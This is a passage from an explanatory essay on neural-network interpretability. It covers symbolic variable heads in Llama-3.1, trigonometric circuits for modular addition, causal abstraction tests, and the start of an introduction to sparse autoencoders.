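If the animals swap roles, the sum is (6, −2, 6, 2), so the two thoughts have different vectors. Multiplying each pair of numbers by (1, 1), adding the results within the pair and halving the total gives the chaser. For the original vector, (6, 2, 6, −2), the result is (4, 2), which is horse, and for the swapped one it is (2, 4), which is cow. Multiplying by (1, −1) instead gives the animal being chased. No single number in the original vector stands for the horse or its role, but the same operation finds the chaser whichever animal it is. The recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. The main drawback is size, because the number of entries multiplies each time one structure goes inside another.

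Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't present in it the way words are present in a sentence, and so can't cause anything. They also complained that Smolensky had shown only that a network could be systematic, when he needed to explain why minds have to be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several answers to the challenge, and says it was generally unclear whether any of them succeeded. Smolensky had designed his scheme by hand, which left open whether a network would learn anything like it from data.

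### A puzzle made of random tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for learned variables in Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads in each. They gave it puzzles like this one:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

The last line of the puzzle begins with "ks" and then "ixe". Each line follows the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other puzzles used the pattern ABB, which would make the answer "ixe". Psychologists have used patterns like these to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

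The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. Nothing in ordinary text links "ixe" to "ks", so the model can't answer from memorised associations between tokens. With two complete lines as examples, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two tokens in the last line. The random tokens don't rule out every shortcut, though. The answer is always the first or second token of the last line, so a model only has to work out which one to copy.

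### Three kinds of attention head

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a vector at the current position, called the query, with one at each earlier position, called the key. It copies a third vector, the value, so it can search by one kind of information and copy another. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head use this separation to solve the puzzle in stages.

In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" act at the third token of each complete line. At the second "iac", such a head finds the earlier "iac" and copies its position in the line rather than its identity. The vector for the third token then contains something like "same as the first", which the researchers call A. The vector for the second "ptest" contains the same A, although "ptest" has nothing else in common with "iac". In an ABB line, the third token would match the second, and the result would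 be B.

In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. They attend to the third token in each of the two complete lines, find A in both, and predict that the next item will also be A. The model now has a variable but no token for it. In later layers, "retrieval heads" use A as their query to find the token with that role in the last line, "ks", and copy it to the output.

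The last step requires the model to have already bound A to "ks". Yang and colleagues did not test this directly, but assumed that the model adds a vector for A to the running vector at the position of "ks", as Feng and Steinhardt had found for pairs such as a person and an attribute. Addition failed for the horse and the cow because both went into one vector, but here each token has its own running vector, so it is clear which token A belongs to.

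### Separating the variable from the token

To show that a head carries a variable, the researchers needed to change the variable while keeping the token the same. They did this with pairs of prompts such as the following:

| Pattern | First line | Second line | Last line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

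The complete lines end in the same tokens in both prompts, and the correct answer is the same. The researchers ran the ABB prompt, stored a head's output at the third token of each complete line, and put it in place of the same head's output in the ABA prompt. This kind of intervention is called activation patching. If the head only carries the token, the patch should have no effect. If it carries the variable, the model should move towards treating the ABA lines as ABB and answering "ixe". Their score for the effect is

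s = (f(c\*)[ixe] − f(c\*)[ks]) − (f(c)[ixe] − f(c)[ks])

Here c is the ABA prompt, c\* is the same prompt with the patch, and f(c)[ks] is the model's raw score for "ks" as the next token. Suppose the raw scores are 12 for "ks" and 8 for "ixe" before the patch, and 11 and 9 after it. The "ixe" score minus the "ks" score goes from −4 to −2, so s is 2, but the model still answers "ks". A positive s means that the patch shifted the raw scores toward the expected answer, though not necessarily enough to change the model's answer. Individual symbol abstraction heads scored at most about 0.5, which multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 1.6.

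The researchers looked for symbolic induction heads by patching the same pairs at the end of the prompt. For retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the two tokens in the last line, which changed the token to retrieve but not the variable. The three effects appeared in the predicted order, in early, middle and late layers, and each came from a fairly small set of heads. The researchers set the threshold for counting a head so that there was less than a 5% chance of any head in the model passing by accident.

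The attention patterns also mostly matched the proposal. For example, the abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA lines, and from the third to the second in ABB lines.

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. If a head carries variables, its outputs should be similar whenever the variable is the same, whatever the token, and if it carries tokens, the reverse should hold. They correlated the similarities they measured with each of these predictions:

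| Kind of head | Correlation with the variable prediction | Correlation with the token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The division of labour between the heads is visible, though the abstraction heads' outputs still contain some information about the token. Even so, a linear probe trained on one set of tokens distinguished A from B with more than 98% accuracy on a completely different set, for both abstraction and induction heads.

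The researchers then switched heads off, starting with those that had the highest patching scores. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads for the task, although they may well have other functions.

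They repeated the patching on 12 more models. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models answered almost perfectly when given ten examples, and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and mostly much smaller, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. But some of their heads passed the tests for the other two kinds, so heads can pass those tests in a model that doesn't carry out the whole procedure.

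### Which training data produce the mechanism

Large models are already trained when researchers study them, so it is hard to find out why they have these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on a version of the puzzle with one complete line and two tokens of the next. (Taylor Webb was also an author of the 2025 paper.) Their standard model, a 12-layer transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, developed symbol abstraction heads in its first layer.

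To measure how much a model relied on a variable, researchers averaged its activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and again over 1,000 ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average and added the second at every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer that the opposite rule would give. This is stricter than the patching score because the answer has to change.

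| What varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples (vocabulary of 10,000) | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary size (two rules) | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The first row provides little evidence about variables, because models trained on 200 examples didn't learn to solve new puzzles. The last row is more informative. In that experiment, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B. If every token has a fixed role, a model can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with other tokens. All the models solved new puzzles of the kind they had trained on, but the flip rate fell as more tokens had fixed roles.

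Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens the model had only seen as A now appeared as B. Models trained with every token in a fixed role failed when the vocabulary had 100 tokens but got every answer right when it had 10,000, presumably because the rule is easier to learn than 10,000 associations. They also measured the flip rates in this experiment on prompts with reversed roles. Some of the models were already failing on those prompts, so part of the drop may reflect general failure rather than the loss of a variable.

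The mechanism still developed with small vocabularies, but later. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer model reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%, which rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller two-layer model had a flip rate of 96% by the time it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut and so had to learn the rule. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and produce new sequences that fit it.

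The transformer's design mattered less than the data. Li and Webb removed several features that seem useful for handling variables, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention that receives the whole puzzle as one long vector. It needed about twice as many training steps, but its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. The results were similar on a second task, where a model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall".

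The multilayer perceptron has no attention heads, so it can't have symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb don't know how it does the task. Its flip rate shows that some direction in its activations switches between the two rules whatever the tokens are. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Llama, where the researchers could trace the variable from one kind of head to the next.

Even the small transformers only partly match Llama. They have no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and seem to apply the rule by rotation. In a simplified picture, the vector at the last position holds the A token along one axis and the B token along another, and the output layer reads only the B axis. For an ABB puzzle, the model leaves the vector alone. For an ABA puzzle, it rotates the vector over several layers until the A token lies along the B axis. As evidence, Li and Webb plotted the activations,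 and also trained probes on one rule and tested them on the other. In the first five layers these probes track which token has which role, and in the last five they track which token is the answer. That fits a rotation, but Li and Webb didn't edit the rotation to see whether the answer would change.

### Is the variable a symbol?

Yang and colleagues say that their results "suggest a resolution to the longstanding debate" between symbolic and neural approaches. They name two properties that make the internal variables symbols. The first is that a variable has the same representation whatever token it stands for, and the probe that worked on unfamiliar tokens supports this. The second is indirection, meaning that the variable points to content stored elsewhere, as A points to "ks". The attention patterns of the retrieval heads support this second property.

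But the task can't show whether the heads carry a variable or something simpler, which might be a switch with two settings, "copy the first token" and "copy the second". The third token is A exactly when the rule is ABA, so a probe that distinguishes A from B also distinguishes the two rules, and Yang and colleagues describe the same probe in both ways. The switch explanation fits their finding that the heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads were largely the same ones that produce "function vectors" (a correlation of 0.86), which other researchers had described as representing the task the model is doing. Testing more rules would help to decide. AABA and ABCA are different rules that end in the same variable, so at the last token a head that carries variables should give similar outputs for both, while a head that carries the rule should not.

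The researchers also tested Llama on two harder tasks. In one, the model had to apply the change from "i j k" to "i j l" to other letters, or make a similar change in the opposite direction. In the other, it had to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. They again found early, middle and late stages, but not always the same heads. The scores for symbolic induction heads on synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other. A symbolic program would use the same machinery for both relations and change only the rule. Llama seems to use a common strategy that different heads carry out for different relations, which is less general than the phrase "symbolic architecture" suggests.

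If the three-stage account is right, the network implements symbols, which is the second side of the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn could welcome that, since they expected networks to be useful only as implementations. But a pointer alone would not satisfy them, because they wanted representations that combine into larger ones, as "horse" and "cow" do in a thought about a chase. The ABA task doesn't require the model to build a larger expression out of A and B. Smolensky's tensor products come closer to meeting that demand because they can take a whole bound structure as a filler, but they are a design rather than something a model learned, as the heads in Llama are.

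The match is also approximate. A short program for ABA and ABB would never make a mistake, while Llama was wrong 5% of the time when given two examples. Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on its subject matter, and they leave open whether language models implement symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them. If the models only approximate them, Smolensky was closer to the truth than his critics.

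Yang and colleagues go further and suggest that networks can acquire these abilities only by developing their own symbol processing. Results from the small models are evidence against this. With two rules and a vocabulary of 100, they solved new puzzles with at least 95% accuracy when their flip rate was 5%, so they seem to have managed for a while without the mechanism. They did need it when the roles were reversed, a test closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity. The same architecture passed or failed this test depending on its training data, which supports the complaint that nothing in a network's design forces it to be systematic. But it also suggests that training data could help explain systematicity, since varied data make shortcuts harder to learn than the rule.

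## Modular addition: when a formula explains a network

Yang and colleagues had the ABA rule in mind before they searched Llama for it. In 2023, researchers who reverse-engineered a much smaller network found a procedure that few people would have thought to look for. The network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, using sines and cosines. Its method can be written in only three lines of school trigonometry, so it is a good case for asking when a formula explains a network and when it only fits the network's answers.

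### Adding on a circle

In modular arithmetic, counting starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 is one more than 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. It learned to add pairs it had never seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

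The trained network places the numbers around a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Moving 113 places along the circle takes k full turns and ends at the starting point, so the angles wrap around just as the numbers do, and adding two numbers only requires adding their angles. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, though, and not the angle itself. To get the cosine and sine of the sum, it needs the angle-addition identities:

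cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and the feed-forward block compute these products between them. To score a possible answer c, the network then uses a related identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output layer can store them as weights and only has to compute a weighted sum. That sum reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer.

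For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give a cosine of about 0.62 and a sine of about 0.78 for the sum, which belong to the angle of 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. At frequency 2 each step is twice as long. The scores for all seven answers are:

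| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone picks out the answer 1, but 0 and 2 come fairly close. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives its runner-up a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so the network needs several. The one Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the runner-up is 8 places from the right answer, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, that runner-up scores about 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

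### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues noticed the circles when they applied one to the network's embeddings. The embeddings had significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas an arbitrary set of embeddings would need most of the 56. The later parts of the network used five of those six.

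The identities also predict that the feed-forward activations should contain the product of the cosines and the product of the sines in equal amounts with opposite signs, because cos(w(a + b)) is the first product minus the second. For frequency 14, the researchers measured 44.6 of the cosine product and −43.6 of the sine product. They checked ten directions in the activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five frequencies, and the predicted term explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output, a total of more than 1.4 million scores across all pairs and answers.

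To test whether the network depends on these quantities, the researchers removed or replaced parts of it, which is called ablation, and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the feed-forward activations | 0.00000012 |
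| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten predicted directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing everything else from the scores improves it slightly. These results are good evidence for the formula, but they also mean it describes a somewhat cleaner network than the one training produced. The other 79 neurons didn't fit a single frequency well enough, and the researchers left them as they were.

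The researchers also used the formula to study grokking. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how much worse it would do without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. It then built the circular method over about 8,000 passes, during which its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The researchers had derived the formula from the finished network, so its success in tracking earlier stages is further evidence for it.

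Running the network on all 12,769 pairs shows how accurate it is without a proof, but only evidence like this can show how it gets its answers. On this evidence, the network comes close to implementing a written procedure in the strict sense, where its intermediate steps match those of the procedure. The procedure uses trigonometry rather than logical rules.

Whether researchers find a formula can depend on which transform they use. When a network learns to multiply modulo a prime number, a standard Fourier transform shows a mixture of nearly all frequencies, and earlier findings suggested that such networks use a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Since 5 is the fifth power of 3, 3 × 5 is the sixth power, which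 is 1. When the researchers analysed the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and they found that the network adds the exponents on a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### The clock and the pizza

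*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two networks trained to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had constant attention, meaning that its attention weights did not depend on the tokens. Both learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard transformer used the method above, which the paper calls the clock.

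The clock has to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b. A standard transformer can do this with attention, because the weight a head computes from one token multiplies what it copies from another. The network with constant attention can't, and it uses a method that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza. It takes the average of the two vectors, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

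midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or in other words which slice of the pizza it is in. This takes absolute values, which a feed-forward block can compute easily. The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

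This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 both equal 1. With frequencies 1 and 2, a clock gives the right answer a score of 2 in both cases, but a pizza gives it 2 for 4 + 4 and only about 0.85 for 3 + 5. The factor falls to 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by running several pizzas at different frequencies. It was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

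The formulas predict measurable differences between the two networks. The pizza method uses only the average of the two vectors, so a small change to either vector should have the same effect on the score. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were, on a scale where 100% means that they point the same way. The similarity was 99.4% in the network with constant attention and 33.4% in the standard transformer. When they isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like reasonable support for the wrong method.

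Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between these two extremes. Strong attention led to clocks and weak attention to pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. Many networks fitted neither description. By the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the methods these networks used for later study. The formula for one network that adds modulo 113 is therefore a poor guide to how another does it, even when both always give the correct answer.

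*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, related to a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. If that is right, whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define when a network implements a procedure. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, and in practice the test goes like this:

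1. Write the procedure as a program with named variables between its input and its output.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network, such as a set of directions at one layer.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by storing the mapped part while it runs on the source and inserting it while it runs on the base.
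5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many other pairs.

Suppose a program for the zebra rule reads short descriptions and has two variables, "horse" and "striped". The base input is "a plain horse" and the source input is "a striped cow", so the program answers "no" to both. If the program runs on the base but takes its value of "striped" from the source, both conditions hold and the answer becomes "yes". A network that implements the program should also switch to "yes" when a researcher makes the same swap inside it. The network can't have copied "yes" from the source, whose answer was "no".

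Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. It is a form of the activation patching used on Llama, with the addition that the program predicts the output after every swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions:

accuracy = swaps where network and program give the same output ÷ all swaps tried

If the accuracy is 100% for all pairs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network under that map. A network can get every answer right and still score below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that is correct in all four cases but scores 81.25%. With two program variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs, there are 32 swaps, and the network and the program disagree in six of them.

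A network may spread a variable over many activations, as the rotation did with youth in the table of animal vectors. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, and rotates back. A training procedure called distributed alignment search looks for the rotation that gives the highest accuracy.

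### A price check in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended this search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it to say "yes" only if an item's price was between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote four programs that solve the task perfectly. All four give the same answers, so Alpaca's answers alone could not show which program it resembled. The table gives the highest accuracy they found for each program across the layers and positions they tried, and the approximate score for a random rotation.

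| What the program's variables hold | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single item | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The test for the two-limit program works like the one for the zebra. For example, the base might have a range of 2 to 7 dollars and an amount of 1 dollar, and the source a range of 3 to 8 dollars and an amount of 9 dollars. The answer is "no" for both, because the base fails only the lower check and the source fails only the upper check. If the source's lower-check result replaces the base's, the answer should become "yes". The program that checks only the lower limit internally leaves the upper check to its output step, so it is a less detailed version of the same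 account, not a competing one.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rotations worked in new situations. A rotation fitted to a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on a range of 2.51 to 5.51. For the two-limit program, adding irrelevant text before the instruction or changing the answers to "True" and "False" reduced the best accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.83. The same search on an untrained network of the same design found rotations that scored up to 0.69, about as much as always giving the most common answer, but these dropped to 0 in the new situations. This control shows that the search can find a pattern where there is no procedure, and that testing on new inputs can reveal the mistake.

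None of the four programs can explain why Alpaca is wrong 15% of the time, because the programs never make mistakes. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the two-limit program still reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same mechanism on these examples and narrowly miss the right output, but they did not test this further. Describing a network with more than one program might improve the explanation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) takes this approach and measures faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy.

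### Many explanations for one network

Wu and colleagues noted that even a program with a perfect score might not be the only correct one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to count the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first, and accepting either.

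The researchers tried only two programs on this network and found 159 ways to map them onto it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each program. They also searched in the opposite direction, first for circuits (parts of the network that can compute XOR by themselves) and then for logical readings of the neurons in them. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent readings each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

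As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these explanations differ only in where they place the same program in the network, which might just mean that the network holds the same information twice. XOR is also unusually easy to fit, because many programs can agree on its four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Addition modulo 113 is far more demanding, with thousands of input pairs and 113 possible answers. Researchers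 could tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm there, but only because they had both formulas to compare, and nobody has counted how many other formulas would pass the same tests.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind several explanations that work, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. Someone who wants to know what the network actually does needs stricter criteria. Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because in these experiments that did not narrow the candidates to one. The researchers look more favourably on a requirement from the full theory of causal abstraction that an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. Interchange intervention accuracy does not enforce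 this requirement. They also recommend testing an explanation in several ways.

### Maps that do the work themselves

A more basic problem is that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs leave the network in different internal states, and that its later layers can produce every output.

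Under these conditions, a flexible enough map can itself carry out the program. If every input produces a distinct state, the map can identify the input from the state and assign the value that the program's variable should have. After a swap, it can select whichever state makes the remaining layers give the program's answer. The network's states then serve only as labels for the inputs. The more flexible probes in the Karel experiment raised the same worry.

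Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on sentences like "Ann and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a peach to", which should continue with "Ann". They used language models from the Pythia family with random weights. These untrained models can't do the task, but non-linear maps still gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the problem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations too easily. Philosophers had presumed that causal requirements would rule out such easy implementations. Swapping activations is a causal test, so the Pythia result suggests that causal requirements aren't enough unless the map is also restricted.

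Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that this removes the problem in their theorem, because a rotation transforms every input the same way and can't store a separate answer for each one. The "mine" and "yours" labels for Othello-GPT are an example of what researchers can gain by insisting on a linear map.

However, some networks appear to store information non-linearly, and a rotation would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of limit a dilemma, since a strict limit can hide a real variable, while a loose one makes the test meaningless, and they know of no principled way to choose a point in between. Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and it isn't part of the definition of causal abstraction.

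Researchers can reduce this problem by treating the map as part of the explanation. They can report its complexity, fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, and test the map on inputs not used to fit it, as Wu and colleagues did. By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but one fitted to a sample of inputs may still fail on others. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training went on. This suggests that the map's simplicity is evidence about the network, even when accuracy alone is not.

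### When a network encodes a knowledge base

In causal abstraction, researchers start with a network and test whether a program describes it. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) instead starts with a knowledge base, a set of logical facts and rules, and defines when a network encodes it. Its first example has two rules and one fact, written with letters. If we replace the letters with statements about an animal, the rules are that Kito is an equine if Kito is a horse, and that Kito is an equine if Kito is a zebra. The fact is that Kito is a horse.

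The network has one neuron for each of the three statements and one hidden neuron. Every neuron adds up its inputs and a constant, and takes the value 1 if the total is at least 0, and 0 otherwise:

- horse: the total is always 1, so the value is always 1
- zebra: the total is always −1, so the value is always 0
- hidden: the total is horse + zebra − 1
- equine: the total is hidden − 1

All four neurons update at the same time. Suppose the network starts with the values 0, 1, 0 and 1, in the order of the list. The values become 1, 0, 1 and 0 after one update and 1, 0, 1 and 1 after two, and then stop changing. If 1 means true, these final values represent Kito as a horse and an equine but not a zebra, which is exactly what a program could derive from the fact and the rules. The network reaches this state within three updates from any of its 16 possible states.

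A semantic encoding generalises this idea. Each state of the network corresponds to some information about which statements are true, and the states it settles into together give the assignments of true and false that satisfy the knowledge base. According to Odense and d'Avila Garcez, many existing ways of building logic into a network fit this definition, including some that use probabilities.

The definition has an advantage over interchange intervention accuracy, because someone who designs a network to satisfy it can prove the match for every state. But it covers less of what happens inside the network. It divides the neurons into visible ones, which have a meaning, and hidden ones, which don't, and it treats two states as equivalent if their visible neurons agree. The hidden neuron in the example could compute something else, as long as the visible neurons still settled to the right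 values. If only inputs and outputs counted as visible, the definition would not distinguish a network that uses the clock algorithm from one that uses the pizza algorithm.

It also takes the meaning of the visible neurons as given. In the example, the designers decided which neuron stands for "horse", and the proof would work equally well if that neuron had nothing to do with horses. Nobody assigns these meanings in a network that learned from data, so someone would have to find a map from its states to the statements, and then a reason to prefer that map to all the others that fit. Sutter and colleagues identified the second difficulty.

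## Sparse autoencoders: naming directions in a network

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that automates part of the search for meaning in the states of a larger, trained network. It breaks the larger network's activations into thousands of directions without using labels, and a language model then proposes a name for each direction. If the names are right, the result is a dictionary for reading the larger network. Tests published in 2026 have made it less clear how much of that dictionary comes from the larger network and how much from the method.

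### More features than dimensions

In Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, the running vector has 2,304 numbers. The model presumably distinguishes far more than 2,304 properties of a text. Superposition, the overlapping of feature directions, would explain how it can. In the hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, only a few properties are present at once, and an activation x is a sum:

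x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than the number of entries in x, and nearly all of the amounts a are zero. This would also explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, since each neuron is part of many directions.

A toy network with two dimensions can hold three features this way. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) for horse, (0, 1) for striped and (−0.6, −0.8) for teapot. A striped horse with 4 units of horse and 3 of striped has the activation (4, 3). We read a feature by multiplying its direction by the activation, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The reading is 4 for horse, 3 for striped and −4.8 for teapot. If negative readings count as zero, the teapot reading becomes 0 and all three are correct.

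If a plain horse (4 units) appears next to a teapot (5 units), the activation is (1, −4), and the readings are 1 for horse, 0 for striped and 2.6 for teapot. The two features partly cancel each other out, so the horse reading falls from 4 to 1. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together or if their directions are nearly at right angles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of such directions.

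### Encoder, decoder and loss

Nobody knows the directions in a real network beforehand, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from a large sample of activations. It has two parts:

- encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list z with one number per feature. W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the list to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with 0. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the list. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and x̂ is the sum of these directions in the amounts that z gives, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small on average:

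loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

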